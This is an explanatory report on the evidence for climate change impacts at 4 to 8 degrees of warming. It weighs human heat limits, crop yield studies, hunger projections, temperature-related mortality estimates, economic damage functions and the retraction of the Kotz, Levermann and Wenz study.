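Air conditioning works at any outdoor temperature discussed here, because it removes both heat and moisture. The cheaper evaporative coolers common in poorer countries fail in humid heat, as sweat does, because water evaporates too slowly. The World Health Organization has advised against using electric fans above 35°C, since they blow hot air onto the skin, but later experiments suggest that fans help young, healthy people at higher temperatures if the air is humid enough.

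People without air conditioning at home could bring their core temperatures back down by spending a few hours in a cooled school or mosque, if they can get there and the power stays on. In a power cut during extreme heat, everyone would face similar conditions to the chamber volunteers, but without being able to leave. Young, fit people would have perhaps six hours or more before heat stroke became likely to kill them, and many old or ill people would have less. Survival would then depend more on backup generators, water and cool basements than on the planet's average temperature.

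### What "uninhabitable" means

Climate & Capitalism's *Social Murder* (2023) reports that at 4 degrees Al Hudaydah can expect more than 300 days a year beyond "the limits of human tolerance", which would make it "almost uninhabitable". The limit is the point at which a lightly active young adult without cooling starts to overheat. The 300 days come from dividing 2,407 hours by eight, not from counting separate days, and those hours make up 27 percent of the year. Vecellio and colleagues conclude that people there would need air conditioning to stay healthy and would have to spend most of their time indoors. That is a grim prospect for a poor port city in a country at war, but it would not make the city impossible to live in.

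A place can be habitable even if its weather would kill people without technology. People live in Siberia, where an unclothed person would die within hours on a winter night. But fire and fur are cheap and work during a power cut, and a warm coat lets people work outside, while nothing comparable exists for humid heat. Whether a hot city empties will therefore depend largely on whether its people can afford reliable electricity and still earn a living there.

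The word "uninhabitable" fits better as warming approaches 8 degrees. In the most humid zones, even a person resting in the shade and soaked with water would then overheat during the worst hours of every year, and a long power cut could kill much of a city. Many people would surely leave such places. But this applies to particular regions and can't support a forecast of human extinction. Even for 10 degrees of warming, Sherwood and Huber expected heat to remove nearly half of the world's habitable land, not all of it.

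## Field trials and crop models: food production

Johan Rockström doubted that the Earth could support eight billion people at 4 degrees of warming, mainly because of food. Researchers have tested such concerns by growing crops in air enriched with carbon dioxide, simulating crop growth on computers, and comparing past harvests with the weather. The simulations and harvest records both show severe harm to maize from warming, but their results for wheat differ. Neither supports the claim that 4 degrees would end global agriculture.

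### How heat, drought and carbon dioxide act on a plant

In photosynthesis, a leaf makes sugar from carbon dioxide that enters through small pores, and it loses water through the same pores. Long (2025), in *Needs and opportunities to future-proof crops*, puts the best temperature for photosynthesis at about 25°C in crops such as wheat, rice and soybean, and at about 35°C in maize and sorghum. Photosynthesis falls steeply at about 10°C above these temperatures.

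Grain is more sensitive to heat than leaves are. Crops mature faster in warm weather, which leaves less time for the grain to fill, and each degree above an average of 15°C during that period cuts wheat yields by 6 percent. Rice loses about 10 percent of its yield for each degree above 25°C while the grain develops, and at 35°C it yields nothing. Heat also damages pollen, so a few very hot days at flowering can ruin a harvest even when the season is mild on average.

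Hot air also draws more water out of leaves and soil, so a field can dry out even where rainfall hasn't changed. Plants can save water by closing their pores, but they then take in less carbon dioxide. Long cites a projection that by 2050 drought will reduce the world's maize yield by 21 percent, up from 12 percent in 1961–2006, and its wheat yield by 15.5 percent, up from 9.6 percent.

Extra carbon dioxide helps maize much less than wheat. In wheat, rice and soybean, the enzyme Rubisco binds carbon dioxide directly from the air inside the leaf. Rubisco also binds oxygen, which wastes energy, and extra carbon dioxide reduces this waste. In maize, a different enzyme binds the carbon dioxide first, and the plant then releases it at high concentration in the inner cells that contain Rubisco. Maize therefore already has nearly all the carbon dioxide it can use. Ainsworth, Sanz-Saez and Leisner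 (2025), in *Crops and rising atmospheric CO2*, estimate that the rise in carbon dioxide since 1960 has increased photosynthesis in bright light by about 35 percent in wheat, 18 percent in soybean and 5 percent in maize.

### What open-air trials measured

Faster photosynthesis doesn't lead directly to bigger harvests, and greenhouse plants are sheltered. So since the 1990s, researchers have released carbon dioxide over plots in ordinary fields. At the longest-running site, in Illinois, instruments record the gas and the wind every four seconds, according to *Two decades of fumigation data*.

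*30 years of free-air carbon dioxide enrichment (FACE)* (2021) combined almost 250 observations from 14 sites on five continents. An extra 200 ppm of carbon dioxide raised the yields of 18 C3 crops, the group that includes wheat and soybean, by about 18 percent when the plants had enough water and nitrogen. Cereals gained less, and legumes and root crops gained more. The average gain fell to 10 percent where nitrogen was short or the crop was about 2 degrees warmer. Maize and sorghum gained only in drought.

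Results vary a good deal by place and variety. The highest-yielding types of rice gained 35 percent, compared with an average of 14 percent. *Possible changes to arable crop yields by 2050* describes a German trial in which winter wheat gained only 7 percent. Ainsworth and colleagues report that extra carbon dioxide did not consistently protect crops from drought in the trials, although many people assumed it would because the leaves lose less water. Plants that grow larger early in the season can use up the water in the soil.

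The food is also less nutritious. Ainsworth and colleagues cite falls of 10 to 15 percent in the protein content of wheat, rice, barley, soybean and potato, and of about 9 percent in zinc and 5 percent in iron across many crops. People could get enough calories and still be worse nourished. Varieties differ widely in these nutrients, so breeders may be able to recover much of the loss.

Researchers have run few of these trials in the hot, dry parts of Africa and the Middle East, and *Six decades of warming and drought in the world's top wheat-producing countries* warns against extending results from elsewhere to those regions. Most trials also stop at around 550 to 600 ppm of carbon dioxide, so they don't show how crops respond to the higher concentrations in the hottest scenarios.

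### Simulated crops

A process model uses temperature, rain, soil and carbon dioxide to calculate how a crop grows through each season. Jägermeyr, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Climate impacts on global agriculture emerge earlier*, ran 12 such models with projections from five climate models. They compared average production in 2069–2099 with the average in 1983–2013, assuming that farmers keep growing the same crops in the same places and in the same way.

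| Crop | Low emissions (SSP1-2.6) | Very high emissions (SSP5-8.5) | Middle half of the results, very high emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maize | −6% | −24% | −38 to −7% |
| Wheat | +9% | +18% | −2 to +39% |
| Soybean | +2% | −2% | −21 to +17% |
| Rice | +3% | +2% | −15 to +12% |

In the very high scenario, cropland warms by about 5 degrees from the reference period. Land in the models warms about 1.5 times as much as the global average, so this corresponds to roughly 3.3 degrees of global warming. About 0.7 degrees of warming had already happened by the reference period, so the results for this scenario apply to global warming of about 4 degrees.

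In that scenario, maize harvests shrink in 85 percent of the combinations of crop model and climate model, and wheat harvests grow in 73 percent. For soybean and rice, some models project larger harvests and others smaller ones. A few models with large gains raise the average for wheat well above the median crop model's gain of 10 percent.

These numbers can change a lot from one generation of models to the next. In 2014 the same project projected a 1 percent rise in maize under very high emissions. Most of the change since then comes from crop models that respond more strongly to heat, and their simulated harvests now match the variation in real harvests much better.

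### Records of real harvests

Statistical studies start from what farmers harvested. Hultgren and colleagues (2025), in *Impacts of climate change on global agriculture accounting for adaptation*, gathered yield data for maize, soybean, rice, wheat, cassava and sorghum from 12,658 regions in 54 countries. These six crops provide two-thirds of the world's crop calories. The researchers estimated how yields respond to weather and how that response varies with local climate, income and irrigation.

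They estimate adaptation the same way, by assuming that farmers in similar conditions make similar choices. If a cool region warms and gets richer, they expect its farmers to become about as good at coping with heat as farmers in equally rich regions that are already hot. Under very high emissions, adaptation and rising incomes remove 23 percent of the losses in 2050 and 34 percent by the end of the century. Under moderate emissions, the figures are 6 and 12 percent. For wheat, adaptation makes no detectable difference.

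Even with adaptation, food production falls by 550 trillion kilocalories a year for each degree of global warming. Under very high emissions, maize yields in the United States fall by about 45 percent by 2100 and soybean yields by about half. Yields of cassava, a staple for many of the world's poorest people, fall by 40 percent in sub-Saharan Africa. Rice yields rise slightly worldwide. Yields fall by up to 41 percent in today's breadbaskets, where farmers have had little reason to prepare for heat, and by 28 percent in the poorest regions.

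### Why the methods disagree about wheat

The projections differ most for wheat. Hultgren and colleagues project losses of 15 to 25 percent in Europe, Africa and South America, and 30 to 40 percent in China, Russia, the United States and Canada. By contrast, process models project an average global gain of 18 percent.

Most of this gap probably comes from carbon dioxide. Statistical studies can compare hot and cool years or regions, but carbon dioxide is nearly the same everywhere and rises steadily alongside better seed and more fertiliser, so its effect is very hard to separate from theirs. Jägermeyr and colleagues could remove that effect by holding carbon dioxide at its 2015 level in their models, and the middle model then shows wheat losing 15 percent.

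They also report the yield gains in their models at several carbon dioxide concentrations. Combining those gains with the losses from about 5 degrees of cropland warming gives a rough idea of how much the result depends on carbon dioxide.

| Carbon dioxide in the air | Maize | Wheat |
|---|---|---|
| 400 ppm (2015 level) | −30% | −15% |
| 500 ppm | −28% | −7% |
| 700 ppm | −23% | +5% |
| 921 ppm (very high scenario, 2069–2099) | −20% | +14% |

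Simple addition is crude, and the full simulations gave −22 percent for maize and +10 percent for wheat at the highest concentration. But the table shows why a large wheat gain is unlikely at 4 degrees. That warming comes with about 700 ppm of CO2 if climate sensitivity is moderate, and less if it is high.

Process models and statistical studies also give different results for other reasons. Process models allow wheat to benefit from warming where cold now limits it. Most of them leave out pests, diseases and waterlogged soil, all of which reduce the real harvests that statisticians study. *Six decades of warming and drought* concludes that warming and drought have already offset the benefit of rising carbon dioxide in the main wheat-producing countries. At 4 degrees, world wheat production would probably change modestly, more likely down than up, with large losses in some countries.

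### The loss at 4 degrees, per person

Hultgren and colleagues' slope makes it possible to estimate the total loss. Going from today's 1.4 degrees to 4 means another 2.6 degrees:

2.6 × 550 trillion = 1,430 trillion kilocalories a year

1,430 trillion ÷ (8.3 billion people × 365 days) ≈ 470 kilocalories per person per day

News reports usually put the drop in food production at 120 kilocalories per person per day for each degree of warming, which would make the loss only 310 kilocalories. The 120 figure is for a population of 12.6 billion. For the 8.3 billion people alive now, the drop is about 180 kilocalories per degree.

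The study's abstract describes the loss for each degree as 4.4 percent of present production. That would put the world's crop harvest at about 12,500 trillion kilocalories a year, or 4,100 kilocalories per person per day, and the loss at 4 degrees at 11 percent. This total is uncertain because the group's summary calls the same 4.4 percent a share of recommended consumption. *Global impacts of heat and water stress on food production* (Kompas, Che and Grafton, 2024) uses a lower total for food produced in 2020, about 9,750 trillion kilocalories. Measured against that total, the loss at 4 degrees is 15 percent.

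Population growth would reduce each person's share of the harvest by more than the warming would. The middle storyline for 2100 has 9.9 billion people, an increase of 1.6 billion. If the harvest stayed the same size, this increase would cut each person's share by 16 percent. Population growth and warming together would cut it from 4,100 to about 3,060 kilocalories a day. That is still more than people need to eat, but a large part of the harvest goes to animals and fuel.

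*Agricultural investments and hunger in Africa modeling potential contributions to SDG2* projected that farm productivity in developing countries would grow by 32 percent between 2010 and 2030 without climate change, and by four percentage points less with it. Losing part of that productivity growth would be serious, because Long cites estimates that the world will need 35 to 56 percent more food by 2050 even without climate change.

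### Why there can be hunger when there is enough food

Noble (2026) reports in *Transforming the global food system for environmental sustainability and food security* that more than 700 million people are chronically hungry, even though food production has risen consistently since the Green Revolution of the 1960s. There are also 878 million obese adults. People go hungry mainly because they can't afford food or can't reach it.

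When a harvest falls short, the price rises until some people buy less. Wealthy households barely change what they eat, but poor households, which may already spend half their income on food, eat less or sell the animals and tools they need to earn a living. They also have to compete with livestock farmers and fuel makers for the same maize. Farmers could slaughter their herds early and leave a huge amount of feed grain for people, but the grain goes to whoever can pay for it.

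Governments can make a food shortage worse by restricting exports. After a severe drought in 2010, Russia banned wheat exports to keep bread cheap at home, which raised the price for countries that depend on imports. If several exporters do this at once, an importing country may be unable to buy enough grain at a price it can afford. Food shortages can also happen without bad weather. Noble describes the fuel and fertiliser shortage that followed the closure of the Strait of Hormuz as a risk to food supplies around the world.

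An average loss of 11 percent could therefore cause famine if it came suddenly, or do little harm if it came slowly to a world with growing incomes and open trade. Warming also reduces incomes in the places most at risk. *Occupational heat stress, heat-related effects and the related social and economic loss* summarises a study which found that 3 degrees of warming could cut farm workers' capacity to work by 30 to 50 percent in sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia.

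### Projections of hunger and the UN's 14 percent

The most widely reported recent figure comes from UNEP, the UN's environment agency. According to Anderson, UNEP warned in its September 2026 assessment that food production could fall by 14 percent by 2050 under high emissions. The figure probably comes from Kompas and colleagues, whose worst case is a fall of 14.2 percent. They modelled the world economy and trade, with heat and water shortages making farmland less productive.

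| Warming path and population | Change in food production, 2020–2050 | Additional people with severe food insecurity |
|---|---|---|
| RCP4.5, middle population growth | −6% | 556 million |
| RCP8.5, middle population growth | −10% | 935 million |
| RCP8.5, high population growth | −14% | 1.36 billion |

By 2050 these paths bring warming of roughly 2 degrees (RCP4.5) and 2.5 degrees (RCP8.5). The 10 and 14 percent results are for the same warming and differ only in the assumed population. More people presumably take more water from farms. Almost a third of the 14 percent headline figure therefore comes from the population assumption, and the figure also depends on an emission scenario that its designers no longer consider plausible.

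The model's treatment of water also looks severe. Kompas and colleagues assume that irrigated land becomes less productive in direct proportion to the rise in water stress, which leaves little room for farmers to waste less water. To count the hungry, they divide the projected food supply by what an average person needs, as if a shortage fell on a fixed number of people and left everyone else's diet unchanged. UNEP seems to have been more cautious, since Anderson reports only "tens to hundreds of millions" at risk of malnutrition.

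Another UNEP report, the seventh *Global Environment Outlook*, gives a far smaller figure. According to the Mail & Guardian, it says that climate change could reduce the food available per person by 3.4 percent by 2050. The two numbers measure different things, but seeing only one gives a misleading idea of how much is known. By Long's figures, the number of hungry people had already risen from 541 million in 2017 to 731 million in 2023. There is a credible risk that hundreds of millions more will go hungry by mid-century, though no model can predict how many of them would die.

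### Bad harvests in several regions at once

Thirty-year averages do not show the bad years, which cause most of the damage. The world can cope with a failed harvest in one major region by drawing on stocks and buying from other regions, but these offer much less protection if several harvests fail together. *Multi-hazard exposure and vulnerability drive rising agricultural risk in global breadbasket regions* lists nine countries and regions that together grew 56 percent of the world's wheat, 56 percent of its maize and 73 percent of its soybeans in 2012.

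Bevacqua, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes*, looked at drought in these breadbaskets in 42 climate models. They counted years with soil dry enough to rank among the driest fifth of years before industrialisation. At 2 degrees of warming, the frequency of such years barely changes in some models but rises above 70 percent in others. In ten of the models, the increase at 2 degrees is well above the average increase across models at 4 degrees.

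Simultaneous droughts could become much more common as droughts in each region become more frequent. Suppose four regions each have a drought in one year out of five, independently of one another. All four then have a drought in the same year about once in 600 years (0.2⁴ = 0.0016). If each region instead has a drought in 70 percent of years, this happens about once in four years (0.7⁴ = 0.24). Real regions aren't independent, because the same ocean and wind patterns affect several of them.

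A dry year of this kind is much less serious than a failed harvest, especially where farmers irrigate. Bevacqua and colleagues also say that others need to check whether the most extreme models are physically plausible, and then run crop models with their output. Their result mainly shows how little is known about drought in the breadbaskets, since the models differ so much at 2 degrees that knowing how warm the world will get would reduce the uncertainty only a little.

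Crop models also omit some risks. Those that leave out pests and waterlogging will miss harvests that fail for those reasons, and simulations of gradual warming don't include a shutdown of the Atlantic Ocean's circulation. Long cites an estimate that losses from extreme events raise the farming capacity the world needs, including reserves, by a further 15 to 20 percent. The pessimists' best argument about food is that a run of bad years could do far more harm than the average loss suggests.

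### Moving farms towards the poles

Farmers could make up some of the losses by growing more in cold countries. Warming lengthens the growing season there and can allow two crops a year in cool temperate regions. When Jägermeyr and colleagues simulated crops on all land, including where none grow today, the largest gains were beyond 50 degrees north, roughly the latitude of southern England and the Canadian prairies. In Stanford's *Climate change cuts global crop yields even when farmers adapt*, Solomon Hsiang, who worked on the Hultgren study, names Canada, Russia and China as the winners.

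But the study itself projects wheat losses of 30 to 40 percent in those three countries. Hsiang was talking about profits, which can rise while harvests fall if prices rise enough. There may also be gains further north that don't show in the national figures. Even so, the projected losses weaken the case for relying on the north.

Soil is the main obstacle to growing crops at higher latitudes. Long expects crops to move there only where the soil is good enough. Much of northern Canada has thin, stony soil, and large parts of Siberia are bog or frozen ground. Fertile soil takes thousands of years to form, so it won't develop as fast as the climate warms. Draining peat or clearing forest for farmland would also release carbon.

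Warming doesn't change day length, either. Long summer days in the north partly make up for the low sun, but in autumn the light fades quickly however mild the weather. Many soybean and maize varieties also flower in response to day length, so breeders would have to adapt them. This is solvable, since breeders have already moved both crops a long way north.

The speed of warming may matter more than any of these factors. New farmland needs roads, grain stores, machinery and people willing to live there. Farmers could probably manage that over the century or more it would take to reach 4 degrees under current policies. But larger northern harvests would do little for a farmer in Niger whose crop had failed and who could not afford Canadian wheat.

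### Agriculture at 4 degrees and above

At 4 degrees, the statistical estimate is that harvests would fall by 11 to 15 percent. In the process models, maize falls by about a quarter and the other three main crops change little on average. Losses would have to be several times larger than either method finds to end agriculture. For Rockström's figure of four billion to be the most people the Earth could feed, harvests would have to fall by about half, or trade would have to break down. The world would still grow a great deal of food, but many farming regions would be in serious difficulty, and food would be more expensive and its supply less reliable.

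Losses beyond that are much harder to estimate. Hultgren and colleagues' straight line gives losses of about 20 percent at 6 degrees and 29 percent at 8, but it is based on weather that farmers have already experienced. In the process models, maize loses about 7.5 percent when cropland warming goes from 1 to 2 degrees and about the same from 2 to 3, so a straight line works reasonably well in that range, but it can't do so indefinitely. A rice field that now averages 28°C while the grain develops would be close to 35°C at 8 degrees of warming, and by Long's figures today's varieties would yield almost nothing. Losses could also grow more slowly than the straight line if farmers switched to sorghum or other hardy crops or planted in a cooler season.

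Few crop simulations go above 5 degrees of global warming, because they depend on climate model runs that mostly end in 2100. Of the five climate models that Jägermeyr and colleagues used, the two most sensitive pass 5 degrees under very high emissions, but only late in the century. Most of the evidence for 6 or 8 degrees is about how heat affects individual plants. It suggests that today's staples would fail across much of the tropics and that cooler regions would have to grow most of the world's food. Nobody has worked out how many people those regions could feed.

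## Statistical records: deaths and economic output

Death registers and national accounts reflect the combined effects of all the mechanisms that heat chambers and crop models test one at a time. A death in a heatwave is recorded whether the cause was heat stroke, a failing heart or a late ambulance. Researchers compare these records with past weather to estimate how many deaths and how much lost income warming will cause. For about 4 degrees of warming, the main estimate of deaths from heat and cold is 83 million by 2100, far below the billions in popular claims. Estimates of lost income range from 4 percent to more than 40 percent.

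### Hot years and hot climates

Over thirty years, some of a region's summers will be hotter than others by chance. If death records show that more people died in the hotter summers, and the same happened in hundreds of other regions, heat is very probably the reason, because a region's wealth, medical care and diet hardly change from one year to the next. Researchers fit a curve of deaths against temperature, then apply it to the temperatures that climate models project.

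That last step is weak because a year 2 degrees hotter than normal is not the same as a climate that is permanently 2 degrees hotter. People who expect heat every summer buy air conditioners and change their working hours, so a curve based on unusual years may overstate the harm. It may also understate the harm, because a farmer can get through one dry year by pumping groundwater or selling cattle, but not thirty in a row. The curve also leaves out effects such as a metre of sea level rise, which have no equivalent in year-to-year weather.

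Researchers can instead compare hot places with cool ones, since people in both have had centuries to adjust to their climate. But Norway and Niger differ in many ways besides temperature, and no statistical method fully separates the effect of climate from the effects of disease, trade or colonial rule. The best recent studies combine the two comparisons, as Hultgren and colleagues did for harvests.

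### Deaths from cold and from heat

A graph of deaths against temperature is usually U-shaped. *Assessing the impact of climate change and rising temperatures on life insurance* (2026) finds that the risk of dying rises below 15°C and above 20°C. Most deaths from a day at 35°C occur within three days, while the effect of a day at −5°C is weaker but lasts for three weeks.

Cold currently kills far more people than heat. *Global, regional, and national burden of mortality associated with non-optimal ambient temperatures* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) attributed about 4.6 million deaths a year to cold in 2000–2019 and about 490,000 to heat. People who think the danger of warming is overstated often cite this ratio, and they are right that milder winters save lives. But the study counts any temperature below the one at which the fewest people die as cold, so many of the 4.6 million died on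 merely cool days, and some died of winter infections that a slightly warmer winter would not prevent.

The balance between winter and summer deaths will also shift as the world warms. *Mortality Forecasting under Climate Risk* (2025) projects fewer winter deaths and more summer deaths in Athens, Lisbon and Rome under very high emissions than under low emissions for 2031–2045, with no clear effect on the yearly total.

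The 2026 edition of the Lancet Countdown, a yearly review of climate and health, estimates that heat killed a record 710,000 people worldwide in 2023 and attributes 71.5 percent of those deaths, or about 508,000, to climate change (Killick, 2026, *1.1.5 Heat-related mortality*). The 2025 edition gave an average of 546,000 heat deaths a year for 2012–2021, according to SEforALL's *Global heat mortality data*. Part of the increase may come from a change in method, because the 2026 estimate uses a new model built on death records from 129 countries. The model assumes that people's response to heat stays the same over time, which could overstate the deaths if people are adapting.

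In *Heat-related urban mortality attributable to human-induced climate change in Europe*, Barnes, Masselot and colleagues estimated that heat caused 50,391 deaths from June to August 2026 in 854 European cities with 173 million residents. They combined daily temperatures with curves relating deaths to temperature for each city and age group. They then repeated the calculation for a world without human-caused warming, in which Europe would be about 2.5 degrees cooler, and found about 32,600 fewer deaths, a reduction of 65 percent. The reduction was smaller, at 57 percent, for the severe heatwave of late June, because heat that extreme would have been dangerous even without that warming.

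These deaths are modelled, not counted from death certificates, but *European summer 'deadliest' for heatwaves* (Beament, 2026) reports that earlier results from the method were consistent with official figures. The toll was far above the 28,000 deaths in 2003 and 29,000 in 2022. *New Lancet Europe report shows increase in heat‑attributable deaths* (PIK, 2026) gives an estimate of 62,000 for 2024, but that figure covers all of Europe, not just its cities, so it doesn't contradict the record.

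About 45 percent of the dead were 85 or older, and fewer than 2 percent were between 20 and 44. In the deadliest summer on record, heat killed roughly one in 3,400 of these cities' residents. That is a public health disaster, but a heatwave would have to be hundreds of times deadlier to threaten a society's survival.

### Projected deaths at 4 degrees

*Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* (Carleton, Nath and colleagues, 2022) uses regional death records from 40 countries to fit curves relating death rates to temperature for three age groups: young children, everyone else up to 64, and people over 64. The curves are U-shaped and steepest for the oldest group. They are flatter where people are richer or already live with heat. The team estimated future adaptation as in the harvest study, and used the same method to estimate curves for countries without good records.

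One projection for very high emissions is about 73 extra deaths a year per 100,000 people by 2100, or about 7 million deaths a year in a world of 9.9 billion people. Death rates would fall in cold regions and rise sharply in hot, poor ones. If people stayed as poor and as unused to heat as they are today, the figure would be about 220 per 100,000, or 22 million deaths a year. The lower projection therefore depends on today's poor countries growing much richer as they warm and spending some of that income on cooling.

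Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, reviewed 100 studies and found only three that were close to global, recent and comprehensive enough to use. One was an earlier version of the Carleton study. Bressler combined the three into a curve that gives the percentage rise in the world's death rate at each warming level, and put the curve into an economic model. In the model's baseline, warming reaches 4.1 degrees by 2100 and causes 83 million extra deaths between 2020 and 2100. If the world instead limits warming to 2.4 degrees, the total is 9 million.

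Most of the projected deaths come late in the century because each additional degree of warming adds more deaths than the one before. Warming of up to 2 degrees causes about 100,000 deaths a year, and warming of 4 degrees causes more than 4 million. The annual figure reaches 4.6 million by 2100, about as many deaths as obesity causes now. These estimates are very uncertain. In the low estimate, an extra tonne of carbon dioxide saves lives on balance, but the chance that the true effect is that low or lower is less than 10 percent. In the high estimate, an extra tonne kills three times as many people as in the central estimate.

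Bressler also calculated that 4,434 tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 would cause one death by 2100. This is close to the 1,000-ton rule, which works out at about 3,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide per death, so it is easy to take one as support for the other. But Bressler's figure is for one more tonne on top of a path that already leads to 4.1 degrees, where each extra bit of warming does the most harm. It can't be multiplied by all emissions to get a total. Reaching 4 degrees from today takes about 5,800 billion tonnes, and dividing that by 83 million deaths gives one death for every 70,000 tonnes. (Some of this gap arises because tonnes emitted in the 2080s have little time to kill anyone before the count stops.)

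Bressler's total of 83 million deaths would be a little over 1 percent of the roughly 7 billion deaths from all causes over the same eighty years. A billion deaths is 12 times that total, and the 4 billion in the actuaries' table is 48 times.

The count stops in 2100, but warming will continue after that. At 4 million deaths a year, a world that stayed at 4 degrees would lose another 400 million people over the following century. Extending a curve of the same shape from Bressler's values at 2 and 4 degrees gives about 13 million deaths a year at 6 degrees and 25 million at 8, or 2.5 billion over a century at 8 degrees. No data support the curve at those temperatures, and it would probably be too low if heat in the humid tropics passed what resting people can survive. The extension does show that a toll in the billions is not absurd for a very hot world if the deaths are spread over a century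 or more. It does not support claims of such a toll at 2 or 3 degrees within a few decades.

### Causes of death the estimates leave out

Bressler's curve includes only deaths linked directly to temperature. It leaves out deaths from infectious disease, war, food shortages and flooding, because he found too few usable global projections of them. Carleton and colleagues' records would include some of these deaths if they rose in hot years, but only on the scale seen so far. Both studies would miss almost all the deaths from a famine after several harvests failed at once, or from a long power cut in a heatwave.

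The estimate of 83 million deaths omits hunger, disease and violence, which are mostly what people who expect billions of deaths have in mind, so it can't refute them. It does make billions of deaths from direct heat unlikely at 4 degrees. Nearly all the deaths in a toll that large would have to come from the omitted causes, for which no comparable estimate exists.

### The human climate niche

*Future of the human climate niche* (Xu, Kohler and colleagues, 2020) compared population density with average annual temperature. People are concentrated in places that average about 11 to 15°C, with a smaller concentration in the warmer lands of the Indian monsoon. The pattern was much the same 6,000 years ago. The paper called this range the human climate niche and projected that by 2070, depending on population growth and warming, 1 to 3 billion people would live outside it if nobody moved.

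*Quantifying the human cost of global warming* (Lenton, Xu and colleagues, 2023) estimates that more than 600 million people, about 9 percent of the population, already live outside the niche. At 2.7 degrees of warming, near where current policies lead, the share would be between 22 and 39 percent by the end of the century. At 3.6 to 4.4 degrees, it would be about half. The paper also estimates exposure to unprecedented heat, which it defines as an annual average temperature of 29°C or more. About 2 billion people would live with that at 2.7 degrees, compared with about 400 million at 1.5.

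Both papers rely on a correlation between climate and where people live. People may be concentrated in mild climates because these are good for human bodies and crops, but rivers, soils, ports and the history of industry also affect where they live, and the method can't separate these causes. Leaving the niche doesn't by itself kill people. More than a million people live in Niamey, the capital of Niger, where the annual average temperature is already about 29°C. They are poor, and many would be better off somewhere cooler, but the city is growing.

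The calculation counts who would be exposed if everybody stayed where they are, so the figures are not a forecast of migration either. Some of those people would leave, some would adapt and some would be too poor to do either. The niche is a useful warning that warming will put a large part of humanity into conditions in which few large societies have developed, but it doesn't show how many people will fail to cope.

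### Damage functions at 2, 4, 6 and 8 degrees

Economists summarise the harm from warming in a damage function, a formula that turns a warming level into a loss of economic output. The best known is the one William Nordhaus used in the 2016 version of his model DICE, where T is the warming in degrees:

loss = 0.236 percent × T²

Martin Weitzman, an economist at Harvard, thought that such curves made extreme warming look far too harmless. In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), he kept the squared term almost unchanged and added a second one that grows much faster:

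share of output left = 1 / (1 + (T / 20.46)² + (T / 6.081)^6.754)

The table compares the two with the 2023 version of DICE, in which Barrage and Nordhaus raised the coefficient to about 0.347 percent.

| Warming level | Nordhaus, 2016 | Barrage and Nordhaus, 2023 version | Weitzman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 degree | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| 2 degrees | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 4 degrees | 4% | 6% | 9% |
| 6 degrees | 8% | 12% | 50% |
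| 8 degrees | 15% | 22% | 87% |

The curves agree up to about 2 degrees, the only range close to anything people have experienced. Above that they diverge because Weitzman and Nordhaus chose different formulas, not because of evidence. Weitzman chose the second term so that the world would lose half its output at 6 degrees and 99 percent at 12, because those losses seemed reasonable to him. Nordhaus kept squaring the temperature because a squared term fitted estimates made mostly for about 2 or 3 degrees. Neither had observations from a world at 6 degrees, so it is a mistake to quote either curve's loss at that temperature as a finding.

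Even the lower part of Nordhaus's curve is weakly supported. According to Bressler, it is a statistical fit to 26 published damage estimates, most of which have very little weight because later work had replaced them or their methods were poor. Deaths account for less than 5 percent of the damage. Among the most influential studies behind the curve, the one that attributes the largest share of damage to deaths dates from 1992 and covers only the United States.

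When Bressler added heat and cold deaths to the model, the estimated harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide rose from $37 to $258, and the warming in 2100 that best balances costs and benefits in the model fell from 3.5 to 2.4 degrees. Much of that increase in harm depends on how one values a life. Carleton and colleagues estimated a smaller harm from deaths, $36.60 a tonne, partly because they gave more weight to lives in rich countries and to people with more years left to live. In a 2019 version of their study, counting every life equally raised the estimate from a similar figure to $149.

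Like projected falls in crop yields, these percentages are losses compared with a world that had not warmed. If income per person grew by 1.5 percent a year for eighty years, it would more than triple. Losing half of that would still leave the world richer than it is today, while Weitzman's 87 percent loss would leave it less than half as rich as today. But growth that steady is hard to imagine at 6 or 8 degrees.

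### Whether a hot year slows growth for good

Since about 2012, economists have increasingly estimated losses from national accounts. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Global non-linear effect of temperature on economic production*, compared yearly growth with temperature in 166 countries from 1960 to 2010. Growth was highest at an annual average of about 13°C and lower at both warmer and colder temperatures, so a warm year tended to help Sweden and hurt India. Applying this relationship to very high emissions, they estimated that the world would be 23 percent poorer in 2100 than without warming. Most countries would lose, and some cold ones would gain.

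This is several times Nordhaus's loss at a similar temperature, mainly because the estimate assumes that heat affects growth, not only the level of output. If heat lowers a country's output by 1 percent but output recovers once the weather cools, a permanently hotter climate leaves the country 1 percent poorer. If heat instead takes one percentage point off growth every year, the losses compound, and after eighty years the country is about 55 percent poorer than it would otherwise have been. Past data don't clearly show which is right. *The GDP-Temperature relationship* (Newell, Prest and Sexton, 2021) tested 800 versions of such models and found that many predicted past growth about equally well, including some with no temperature effect. The versions in which heat lowers output, but not later growth, gave losses of 1 to 3 percent by 2100. Those in which it changes growth gave results ranging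 from an 84 percent loss to a 359 percent gain.

### The retraction of Kotz, Levermann and Wenz

In April 2024 the journal *Nature* published *The economic commitment of climate change*, by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute (PIK). Using economic data from more than 1,600 regions, they projected that world income would be 19 percent lower by 2049 than without further climate change, almost regardless of future emissions. Under high emissions, they projected a 62 percent loss by 2100. The Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and financial regulators, built the results into its climate scenarios, according to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn’t broken*.

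In August 2025 *Nature* published two critiques. Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang showed that the result depended heavily on Uzbekistan, whose regional data for the late 1990s contained errors. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 fell from 62 percent to 23 percent, the same figure that Burke, Hsiang and Miguel had found a decade earlier. Christof Schötz pointed out that neighbouring regions share weather and economic shocks, so the 1,600 regions contained much less independent evidence than had been assumed, and the true uncertainty was much wider.

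Kotz and colleagues told Retraction Watch that they "broadly agree with the issues raised". According to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they corrected the data and method, but *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and they withdrew the paper on 3 December 2025. Their corrected analysis, *Author correction of "The economic commitment of climate change"* (2025), puts the mid-century economic loss at 17 percent and widens the range from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent.

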